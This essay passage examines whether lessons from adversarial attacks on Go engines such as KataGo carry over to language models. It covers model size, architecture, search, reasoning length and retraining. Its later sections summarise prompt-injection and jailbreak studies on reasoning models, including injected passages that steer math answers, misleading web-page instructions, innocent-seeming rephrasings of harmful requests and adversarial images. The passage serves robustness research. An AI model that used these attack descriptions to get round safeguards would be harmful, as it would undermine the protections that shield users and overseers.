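*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained specifically to reason, did much better than earlier models on many of the same tests. But in all four of the tasks compared, o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so neither these results nor the earlier figures show how large the effect is today.

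A language model made a related kind of mistake in Go. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) asked a language-based Go agent whether a move would leave a group in atari, meaning with exactly one liberty. The test used 1,000 pairs of positions, where the right answer was yes for one and no for the other. The agent got both right in only 14.6% of pairs and answered yes to both in 58.1%. It also did worse on larger groups. The paper suggests that the agent recognises the look of a group with few liberties without reliably counting them. Wu suspects that Go engines also use a shortcut based on appearance, but the parallel is loose because this agent is not a superhuman player and the test did not involve rings.

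Language models can also have gaps in their training on individual tokens, the words or pieces of words from which they build text. Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before pretraining, and some tokens then hardly ever appear in the training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) is about detecting these under-trained tokens automatically. A developer can check every token in a vocabulary, but there are too many Go positions and possible requests to a language model to check them all.

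### Fewer gaps per subject, but more subjects

Broad training data may help a model by including examples of situations that a narrower system would never meet. It may also teach the model a general procedure that many subjects require, which the model can then apply where examples are scarce. Self-play did little to train KataGo to handle loops correctly, but a system trained on loops in road maps, family trees and computer programs might learn a correct method and use it in Go. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 is consistent with this, although o1's reasoning training may explain it just as well. However, GPT-4's training data presumably included many descriptions of shift ciphers, and the model still did not apply the procedure reliably to an uncommon shift.

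A broader system also has more places to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a system trained on one subject has 50 blind spots, while a system trained on 10,000 subjects has one in each. The second system has a fiftieth as many blind spots in any given subject, but 10,000 in total. Those subjects also form about 50 million pairs, most of which are hardly ever discussed together in any text. The gift error came from such a pairing, of a familiar shape and a familiar rule that seldom affected each other. A model that has learned general procedures won't need examples of every pair, but if it has learned shortcuts that fit the common pairs, broader training will have moved its blind spots to wherever there is little text.

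On current evidence, broad pretraining probably makes a blind spot less likely in any one familiar task, but there is no good reason to expect that it removes them all. It may also make some easier to find. McCoy and colleagues could guess where GPT-4 would fail by asking what is rare on the internet, whereas Go players used open engines for years without suspecting that the engines had a weakness involving rings of stones. A language model's blind spots are also easier to reach, because any user can type the rare request directly, while KataGo's attacker has to build its ring over some 200 moves against an opponent that is trying to win.

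## Network size and architecture

Frontier language models differ from game engines in size as well as in training data. KataGo's networks have tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the largest language models probably have trillions. A sceptic can argue that KataGo learned a shortcut for rings because its network was too small to hold a correct method, and that a much larger network would have room for one. The type of network could also explain the failure. Researchers have tested the effect of network type directly in Go, but the evidence on size comes mostly from theory and from language models.

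### Counting parameters

The log of KataGo's public training run identifies each network by its dimensions but doesn't list parameter counts. In b40c768nbt, for example, 40 is the number of blocks (small stacks of layers) and 768 is the number of channels (values the network keeps for each point on the board). Counting the weights in each block gives estimates of roughly 236 million parameters for this network, 73 million for b28c512nbt (a type the project introduced in 2024), and 47 million for the 40-block, 256-channel network that first lost to the ring attack. These estimates are consistent with a user's remark that KataGo's largest files are under a gigabyte, because a gigabyte holds at most 250 million parameters at four bytes each.

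Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, publishes the parameter counts of its networks. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) compares the project's best convolutional network, T78, with four transformers, the type of network that language models use. It measures strength by the rating of each policy network when it plays without search.

| Network | Date | Parameters | Elo compared with T78 |
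|---|---|---|---|
| T78 (convolutional) | December 2021 | 194.5 million | – |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 million | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 million | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 million | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 million | +270 |

BT2 is much stronger than T78 with fewer than half the parameters, so parameter count is a poor predictor of even average-case performance when the designs differ. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied a Leela network with 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

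The developers of the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes. One outside guess from 2026 is that the biggest have about ten trillion parameters, with about one trillion active at a time. If that is right, they are thousands or tens of thousands of times larger than KataGo's b40c768nbt.

But a language model has to divide its parameters among many subjects. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models predict which move a human player would choose, using 884,049 positions from online games. Its chess network with 5 million parameters was right 55.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for GPT-3.5, which the paper lists at 175 billion parameters. Predicting human moves is not the same as playing well, but the comparison shows that a huge general model can have less knowledge of one subject than a tiny specialised one. The size objection also doesn't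 apply to every other superhuman system. According to someone who worked on AI weather forecasting, a model with around 100 million parameters, well within the size range of game engines, can beat the best physics-based forecasts.

### What theory promises a larger network

The best-known theoretical argument that size helps is *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke. It concerns a function's Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. A network with a large L may change its answer sharply when somebody alters the input only slightly, as happens in attacks on image classifiers. Suppose that a network with p parameters closely fits n training examples, each made up of d numbers. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Bubeck and Sellke prove that

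L ≥ √(nd/p).

A standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each. Roughly 60,000 parameters could be enough to fit the labels, but the bound on L would then be √784, or 28. Lowering the bound to 1 would take 784 times as many parameters, about 47 million. Fitting data smoothly therefore takes far more parameters than just fitting it, which may be one reason very large networks work well.

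The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits them more closely than it could by learning only the true pattern. The output must also vary smoothly with the parameters, whose values can't be extremely large. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on almost all of them. Points drawn from a high-dimensional bell curve meet this condition. It is unclear how well it describes board positions and sentences, which are discrete.

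Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a minimum for L. It rules out a smooth fit by a network that is too small, but does not guarantee one by a larger network. Many settings of a large network's parameters fit the same training data, some smoothly and some not, and the theorem does not determine which of these training will reach.

The bound also depends on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data. KataGo's run has produced about 5.4 billion rows of training data, each recording roughly one position, or about 23 rows for every parameter of b40c768nbt. Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. The comparison is rough because a token and a Go position are not equivalent examples, but it gives no reason to think that language models have more spare capacity per example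 than KataGo does.

The result is also hard to apply to Go for a more basic reason. An image classifier should be smooth, because a little noise shouldn't change its answer from cat to dog. But in Go, one stone can decide the game, so a correct evaluation has to change abruptly. KataGo's error with rings is nearly the opposite of the one the theorem describes. Its estimate hardly changes while the attacker fills the ring's liberties, so a smoother network might make the same mistake.

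### Larger language models under attack

Experiments on language models have varied size more directly. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained families of open models, ranging from under 10 million to over 10 billion parameters, to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. They then ran automated attacks that add text to an input to make the model misclassify it.

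Larger models were not consistently more robust to adversarial attacks when they hadn't been trained against them. Size did help with adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples chosen to make it fail, because larger models needed fewer of these examples to reach a given level of robustness. But they used so much more compute per example that reaching the same robustness took more compute in total.

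Attackers' success rate also rose smoothly as they used more compute. At every size tested, an attacker gained more from extra compute than a defender gained from extra adversarial training. The trend with size suggests that defenders of very large models might eventually have the advantage, but this is an extrapolation to models bigger than any in the study. The classifiers were also far from superhuman. Still, a thousandfold increase in parameters did not reliably remove such failures, which is evidence against relying on size alone to do so.

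Gleave, who worked on both this study and the Go attacks, had said in the 2023 LessWrong discussion that the Go experiments led him to expect less improvement in robustness from scale than he had before. He had previously given some weight to findings that image classifiers become harder to attack when they learn from more data. But "scale" can mean several things. KataGo is very capable but small, so its defeat is only weak evidence about what a network with a trillion parameters would do.

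Depth clearly matters in Go, because a convolutional network with few layers cannot relay information from one end of a large group to the other. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a popular six-block network has too few layers to take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak when very large groups are in danger. Six blocks of two layers carry information roughly 12 points, while a full-sized board is 19 points wide. The main networks are deep enough to avoid this limit but still misjudge rings. If Wu is right that running totals circulate around a ring, more layers could make the miscounting worse by letting the totals go around again.

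### Engines without convolution

Wu's account suggested that the convolutional network was a likely cause, and people on LessWrong suspected the same. Gleave replied that his team had tried convolutional networks with wider filters, which take in a larger patch of the board at each step, and had seen no improvement. He called this weak evidence because those networks had learned from old KataGo games instead of generating their own. A better test was to train an engine with a different architecture from scratch.

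Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer, which took 563 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 563 days. The network learned only from self-play, so it could not have copied the ring error from a convolutional engine.

The transformer was weaker than KataGo. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on the experiment, gives it a rating of 3,877 with 32,768 visits per move, comparable to the best professionals and just short of superhuman. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's best network from late 2023 needed only 64 visits to reach a superhuman level. The transformer therefore relied much more on search for its strength.

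With 65,536 visits, the transformer won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after mistakes in the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that earlier engines had also misplayed. KataGo's developers had addressed that weakness by training on hand-constructed positions, which the transformer's training did not include. Ryan Li, the professional who won that game, agreed to avoid the pattern in a rematch, and the transformer won. A second known weakness of Go engines therefore seems to have reappeared in a different type of network, which again suggests that the cause is the training they share.

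The original ring attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, well below the setting at which the transformer matches top professionals. The attacker plays at a beginner's level, so even these few wins are hard to explain unless the transformer has a related flaw. After the team trained the attacker further against the transformer, it won 78% of games against the 65,536-visit version. The retrained attacker tended to leave little open space on the board and to build small groups inside the ring. Pelrine himself also beat the 65,536-visit version with a ring attack.

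One commenter who suspected convolution doubted beforehand that the experiment would settle much. Switching to a transformer would change so many things that the new network might have a quite different weakness. It had the same one, which is more informative than a different weakness would have been. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where no two points are far apart, so long distances are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might avoid the problem. With convolution ruled out, they leave two candidates, AlphaZero-style training and deep learning more generally. This experiment cannot separate them because it kept both.

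A transformer can also learn faulty shortcuts. The Leela team examined a part of BT4 that identifies which enemy pieces can move to a given square. In one position, it treated a knight as able to reach a square two steps away along a diagonal, which is a bishop's move. The team suspects that, because another knight and a bishop really could reach the square, this part of the network used a rule of thumb that picked out every enemy knight or bishop a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away, without checking that the type of piece matched the type of move. The mistake may not have affected BT4's choice of move, since other parts of the network could correct it. But BT4 had direct access to both squares, so the cause can't have been a failure to carry information across the board.

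### A hybrid that resists the old attack

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides more favourable evidence for the architectural explanation. It compares a network of ten convolutional blocks with a hybrid in which three of the ten blocks are transformer blocks. Both networks learned from the same million games between strong human players, so any difference in results is probably due to their design.

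The attacker played each network 30 times from each of 24 openings. The openings came from the original attacker's games against KataGo, and each already had a ring on the board.

| Measure | Convolutional network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the ring attacker | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Error in judging who owns the ring (mean squared error) | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

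The hybrid was also the better player, winning 60.9% of its games against a set of small KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. This difference in strength is far too small to explain the hybrid's gain against the ring attacker. Convolution may therefore make the error worse, although the error can occur without it.

The reduction from 70% to 24% does not measure how well the hybrid would withstand a determined opponent, because Ju and colleagues used the existing attacker, which had learned to beat KataGo, and report no attempt to train it against their hybrid. Against the vision transformer, the attack hardly ever worked before such training but won most games after it. The 720 games against each network also come from only 24 openings, so they are much less varied than a reader might expect from that many games. Neither network learned by self-play, so the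 results do not show how the hybrid design would perform under KataGo's kind of training.

The evidence from image recognition is no clearer. Tseng and colleagues cite several studies that found vision transformers modestly more robust than convolutional networks and several others that disputed this. Some attacks that alter only a patch of the image work better on transformers.

### KataGo's transformers

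The question of architecture now applies to KataGo, the strongest public Go engine, which released its first official version with transformer support on 29 July 2026. Its developers described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. On 25 August they added the first transformers to the main training run and announced that self-play would soon switch to them. The highest-rated network in the run is now a transformer, kata1-tf3-b11c768, although the developers reported in mid-September that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back. Leela switched to transformers earlier, and Monroe and colleagues credit their transformer design with adding more than 100 Elo to the engine.

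There appears to be no published adversarial test of KataGo's new transformer networks, and the project's log contains none. Their higher ratings don't show how well they resist attacks, and neither would a match against the original ring attacker, which the retrained convolutional networks had already learned to beat. A useful test would be to train a new attacker against one of the transformers and another, with the same amount of compute, against a convolutional network that had learned from the same games.

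## Search during play and reasoning before an answer

Whatever type of network an engine has, the network only supplies estimates, and tree search chooses the move. Search could make the ring attack either more or less worrying. It should expose the network's mistakes before the engine plays them, so a mistake that survives millions of simulated continuations is surprising. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* makes this point, noting that most earlier work on robustness had studied networks without search. But a language model doesn't choose its words by tree search, so a failure of search might be specific to game engines.

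KataGo loses to the cyclic attacker even more often without search, so this second reading can't mean that search causes the ring error. The error starts in the network, and search partly corrects it. A language model that answers immediately has no such correction. Whether reasoning in writing first would correct a model's errors more reliably depends partly on why search so often fails to help KataGo.

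### How an engine decides which moves to examine

Each visit starts from the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. At every position along the way, the engine follows the move with the highest score:

score = V + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

V is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through this move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network assigns to it. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of those visits that took this move, and c is a constant that sets how widely the engine explores. V steers the search towards moves that have turned out well, while the other term steers it towards moves that have a high prior but few visits. An untried move has no average, so KataGo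 gives it a provisional V somewhat below the average for the position. When the search ends, the engine generally plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose that c is 1 and that a single reply refutes KataGo's plan. The policy network gives this reply a prior of 0.001, and its V is 0.5 below that of the favourite reply, on a scale where 1 is a certain win. The favourite soon has nearly all the visits, so its exploration term is negligible. The refuting reply gets its first visit only when 0.001 × √N exceeds 0.5, which takes about 250,000 visits. With a prior of 0.01, it would take about 2,500.

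One visit to the refuting move helps little if the value network also misjudges the resulting position. The move's estimated value V then stays low, and because its visit count n is now 1, the search does not visit it again until it has made a million visits in total. After ten million, it has visited the move six times.

A gap of 0.5 is probably larger than the usual gap in a ring position. An engine that is 99% sure of winning rates nearly all of its opponent's replies as hopeless, so the refuting reply can't look much worse than the others. With a gap of 0.05, the search first tries that reply after 2,500 visits. But capturing a ring with three liberties takes three moves. If all three have the same prior and gap, the search tries each one only after the move before it has had 2,500 visits, so finding all three takes about 16 billion visits. This estimate shows how a thousandfold increase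 in search can achieve so little, although real priors vary from move to move and KataGo does sometimes escape when it searches ten million continuations.

But search can correct the error once a visit reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly. For example, after the ring is captured on the simulated board, the network can no longer misevaluate it. The refuting line then scores well for the opponent, and the search keeps returning to it. So search corrects an error quickly if only a few unlikely moves separate the current position from one that the network evaluates correctly.

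The selection rule could also make blind spots worse in engines than elsewhere. Because KataGo's policy network learns from the search's choices, a good move that the search hardly ever visits gets an even lower prior in training, and later searches visit it even less. Developers counter this by adding random noise to the priors during self-play, but noise rarely produces a whole sequence of unlikely moves. Pretraining on human text doesn't create this feedback loop, but a language model that later learns from its own attempts at solving problems might have one, because training can't reward an approach that the model never tries.

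### Deep and shallow errors

Some of KataGo's errors disappear with very little search. As a baseline for their trained attackers, the Go researchers wrote a program that plays random legal moves around the edge of the board. It won 45% of games when KataGo had Black and did not search, but none of their scripted attacks, including this one, worked well once KataGo had four visits per move. The pass attack mostly stopped working with slightly more search. Even with an accurate model of KataGo's search, it won 88% of games against 8 visits per move but only 8% against 16.

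Stopping the gift attack takes more search. Tseng and colleagues report that it won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a superhuman setting. The attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches further, presumably because the error is only two or three moves deep. The simulator also applies the superko rule, which the network seems to overlook, so the search finds the loss once it follows the line far enough.

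Ring attacks usually still work when the engine searches much more. Pelrine, playing by hand, beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. The following results are for attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against versions of KataGo that had already been trained on ring positions.

| KataGo version under attack | Attacker's win rate with less search | Attacker's win rate with more search |
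|---|---|---|
| Official network, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Official network, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| Researchers' retrained network, first attacker | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Researchers' retrained network, second attacker | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

The second attacker against the retrained network also captures rings, but eight times as much search almost stops it. A ring on the board therefore doesn't by itself make an error resistant to search. In the example Tseng and colleagues describe, the decisive mistake is filling the last liberty of one's own group, which a person could avoid by playing anywhere else. The loss follows immediately, so even a modest search should find it. Alternatively, this attacker may never have learned to set deeper traps, because its training stalled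 at that level.

Tseng and colleagues judge how well search protects an engine by comparing how quickly its results improve as it searches more, first against an attacker and then against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. None of the retrained engines improved nearly as quickly against the strongest ring attackers as against their own copies, although they did fairly well against the gift attack. Extra search therefore helps KataGo more in ordinary games, where its network is already reliable, than in the positions where it most needs help.

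### What written reasoning has instead of a simulator

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning, like a larger number of visits, uses more inference-time compute (computation during use rather than training). But a Go engine's simulator can't make an illegal move or leave a captured stone on the board, and when a simulated game ends, the actual result replaces the value network's estimate. A language model reasoning about a contract has no such simulator. The same network that misread a clause also generates the reasoning, predicts what follows from each step and evaluates the conclusion, so longer reasoning may just repeat the misreading.

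Programming is closer to Go. A model that can run its code can see what the program does, and tests can expose a wrong answer however plausible the reasoning looked. But a program can pass every test and still fail on a rare input that nobody tested. Formal mathematics is closer still, because a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step mechanically. The remaining risks are faults in the checker and a formal statement that doesn't express what the mathematician meant. Neither kind of check helps the model choose which approach to try, just as exact rules don't help KataGo with a move it never examines.

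Written reasoning has the advantage that a language model can change its method partway through. Instead of judging a group's safety by its appearance, it could list the liberties one at a time and check for repeats. KataGo applies the same networks at every position in its search tree, so searching further doesn't change how it judges a ring. Longer reasoning might therefore repair errors that longer search can't, provided the model recognises that it needs a different method and carries it out correctly.

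### Whether longer reasoning makes language models harder to attack

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how long two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. They did not train the models against the attacks. In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring an inserted passage that tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It also fell to zero in most tests in which a web page contained misleading instructions.

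The decline was not always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because a model that barely reasons can't do the extra multiplication. Further reasoning eventually defeated the attack.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, a real gain but not enough to stop a patient attacker. The averages for the three levels in between were 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9, so the improvement was uneven, and each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

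Reasoning helped much less when it was unclear what the rules required. Some requests for harmful information have an innocent version that yields much of the same material, and attackers found such versions within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's rules and the program that graded its answers, rather than to a lack of robustness. They may be right, but the finding still limits how far the arithmetic results extend to ordinary use, where many rules are ambiguous. Go doesn't have this problem, because its rules settle who has won.

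Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, at all but the lowest reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops. But those cases may have been harder, which could both lengthen the reasoning and help the attacker, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning made the model more vulnerable.

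In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, raising the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000. One model, QwQ-32B, resisted injected instructions in about 35% of cases at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. As in the OpenAI study, longer reasoning barely changed how often models refused harmful requests.

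The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. For injected instructions, the share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning contained nothing that the attacker wanted fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of giving the attacker something useful, the probability that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

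1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p = 0.0001, for example, the bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The reversal is therefore partly a product of the measure, since a longer text has more places for unwanted material to appear, even if the final answer is safe. It still matters when the attacker can read the reasoning and wants a secret from it, or when a model acts while it reasons, for example by running a command. A Go engine can examine a losing move a million times without harm, because only the move it plays affects the game. An AI agent may do damage before it has reasoned far enough to notice its mistake.

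The closest parallel to KataGo's rings comes from models that answer questions about pictures. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that extra reasoning helped little in the OpenAI study when pictures were altered to mislead a model. The success rate of attacks on a version of o1 fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest reasoning level. They suggest that extra reasoning helps only if training has already prepared the model to interpret the altered input. To test this, they asked five models to classify 200 pictures, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

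| Model | Training against altered pictures | Accuracy on original pictures, without and with reasoning | Accuracy on altered pictures, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | No special training | 63.5%, 68.5% | 27.0%, 27.5% |
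| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | No special training | 57.0%, 67.5% | 13.0%, 18.0% |

The two large models chose from 1,000 possible answers and the others from 30, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. On altered pictures, reasoning produced a statistically significant gain only in the two models trained to resist such alterations. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because reasoning corrected a net 13 answers for the LLaVA model without this training and 19 for the lightly trained one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The large models' results do at least show that size alone doesn't make reasoning effective here.

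McDonald and colleagues have better evidence from a single reasoning model, which they tested before and after training its image-processing network to resist alterations. Thousands of tokens of extra reasoning brought a significant gain only after that training. When the picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the snout came up 28 times in the retrained model's reasoning. It came up four times in the reasoning of the original model, which described the snout as absent and answered wrongly.

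KataGo's search has a similar problem with a ring, since it repeatedly uses a value network that rates the doomed stones as safe. But the pictures had been altered specifically to confuse a network, while a ring consists of ordinary stones in an unusual arrangement. Reasoning may help more with errors like the ring, because the model has accurate information and only has to use it better. The tests with misleading text fit this idea, since those models could read both the instructions and the inserted passage correctly, and longer reasoning often helped them follow the instructions.

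## Whether retraining removes a known weakness

Unlike search and written reasoning, retraining changes the network that makes the errors. The sceptic in the LessWrong discussion thought new training would almost certainly remove the ring error, and KataGo's developers were already trying this. Tseng and colleagues later tested how well that retraining had worked and tried a more intensive version themselves.

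Whether either attempt succeeded depends on what counts as removing a weakness. The sceptic had one attack in mind, but Tseng and colleagues set two broader requirements. The first is that a player of ordinary skill should never be able to take over from the engine during a game and, without hindsight, consistently get a substantially better result. The second is that training an attacker that beats the engine should take a large amount of compute. Every engine they tested fails the first requirement, because an amateur can nearly always stop a ring attack, typically by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

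### Practice on ring positions

Starting a small share of self-play games from ring positions was an effective defense against the original attacker. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project website, reports that the May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that attacker without any search. The December 2023 network, playing with search, never lost to it.

The researchers then continued training the attacker against the retrained networks. Its win rate against the May 2023 network rose to 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, and it now built the ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Against the December network, Tseng and colleagues report that its win rate recovered from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute used to train the defended engine. They don't give a visit count for the 92%, but it probably applies to fairly light search, since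 their detailed results show the attacker winning 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

Training on rings could hardly have prevented the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions, so the training didn't cause the weakness.

In February 2024 the developers added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker, which had won 91% of its games at 512 visits, won none of 200. The ring attacker's win rate dropped much sooner than the original attacker's had after the first patch. The researchers then trained an attacker that builds a bigger, more oblong ring, and it won most of its games against the May 2024 network. Because they started from an earlier attacker, this one needed only 293 GPU-days of further training, compared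 with about 41,500 for all of KataGo's training.

That comparison understates how much compute attacking takes relative to defending, because nearly all of KataGo's training went into ordinary Go. From December 2023 to May 2024, KataGo trained for about 8,000 GPU-days, and a few tenths of a percent of its games began from special positions. If those games took a proportional share of the compute, the defence used about 15 to 40 GPU-days, a small fraction of what was needed to break it.

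### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If a known attack is so easy to defend against, a developer could keep finding attacks and training against them until none were left. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original attacker. In each round, the victim trained until its results against the attacker stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new victim.

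At 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against its current attacker, and generally beat all the earlier ones too. Over the nine rounds, the victims' training took 282 GPU-days and the attackers' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the victim trained for 8 GPU-days and the next attacker for 1,195.

The ninth victim still lost 42% of its games to the ninth attacker at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained two attackers without access to the earlier rounds, as an outsider would have to. One won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the victim's training compute, and the other won 91%. Oddly, the second attacker passes for its first few moves. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project website, says that changing one of KataGo's settings defeats this attacker, but that training with the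 changed setting would probably have produced a different one.

Both attackers nearly always lost once the victim had 4,096 visits, so the retraining did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues say that the new attacks generally took more compute to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The extra compute depends on how much the victim searches, though. After 500 GPU-days, the first attacker was winning over 60% of games when the victim had 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker learned to exploit the original network.

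The ninth victim may still be vulnerable at high visits to an attacker that starts from scratch. The ninth attacker shows that some ring attacks survive deep search, and attackers don't improve at a predictable rate. The original attacker's win rate, for example, jumped suddenly.

The network was also weaker in ordinary play after the nine rounds. At 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the ninth victim, a difference of about 115 Elo. Some of that loss may come from shortcuts in the training setup, which left out several of KataGo's usual features.

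The experiment ran for nine rounds but was still a limited test of repeated retraining. Each attacker started from the previous one, and all nine captured rings, so the victims practised against a single family of attacks. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against their own victims at 16 visits or more, which left the next victim with little to learn from. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go engine completely, and that the obstacle is the time needed to find them.

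### Many variants of one weakness

The nine rounds of retraining suggest that fixing one weakness did not create the next. The victims kept beating old attackers, so the old weaknesses did not return. The ninth attacker also beat every earlier victim, so the weakness it exploited had been there from the start. A commenter on the article by Gleave and colleagues had suspected that retraining just moved the vulnerability around, "like squeezing a balloon". Removing weaknesses one at a time is better for the defender than moving them around, provided they eventually run out.

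New ring attacks may keep appearing for some time, because there are so many kinds of ring position. For that reason Wu, commenting on the work of Tseng and colleagues, gives little importance to the differences between the ring attacks, including the one that beat the vision transformer. He regards only the gift attack as distinct.

This gives the sceptic some support. Many attacks on KataGo have exposed only two separate flaws, and a network that handled rings correctly would resist all but one of those attacks. However, KataGo trained on many examples of rings and seems to have learned the particular variants instead of the general idea, which a person can explain to a novice in a few minutes. An extra input that marks closed chains of stones might teach it the general idea more directly, but Tseng and colleagues did not test one.

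Retraining has also had limited success in two systems that, unlike KataGo, neither play games nor learned by self-play. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Retraining cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, but a new attacker then found a different weak point. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025), a program that marks students' answers got better at detecting the tricks it had trained on but did less well on tricks it had not seen.

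### From Go to chatbots

Gleave told Scientific American that failure in Go leaves little near-term prospect of fixing jailbreaks in ChatGPT, an argument from an easier case to a harder one. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, told the magazine that the Go study was some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly as intended.

Tseng and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that Go is the easier case. First, Go engines are much further above human level than the image and language models of 2024 were. Second, an attacker can only make legal moves. Third, Go is zero-sum, so playing well and resisting attack should not conflict in principle. Fourth, people understand the ring attack well enough to teach beginners how to stop it. The second reason seems the strongest, since nobody can list everything a user might type into a language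 model. The third is true of perfect play, but the ninth victim lost rating points, so the conflict can still arise in training.

In other respects, a Go engine is harder to defend than a chatbot. The engine has to choose a move in every position, while a chatbot can decline a doubtful request and a second program can screen what it writes. The Go attackers could play as often as they liked against an engine that was never updated, but a company can notice repeated attacks on its chatbot and update the model. Tseng and colleagues suggest such defences might be possible for Go but didn't test them. Language models also start with a far broader range of concepts, and Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples of an attack to learn to resist it.

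The argument also assumes that people made a serious attempt to solve the problem in Go. The nine rounds of defensive training took 282 GPU-days, or 1.3% of the compute used to train the 2022 network, and KataGo's developers devoted well under 1% of self-play games to the problem. Nobody has trained a Go engine for robustness on anything like the scale used to train for strength. The results therefore show that modest retraining fails even in a favourable setting, which is enough to refute anyone who expects a quick patch to work. They are much weaker evidence of what a leading AI company could achieve with a large part of its training budget.

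### Retraining language models

OpenAI has since tried something closer to that. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to attack other language models while a varied group of defenders trained against it. This took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for the company's recent production models. OpenAI then used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted every attack in a human-written collection from a 2025 competition. On types of attack and task that the company had kept out of training, it resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks.

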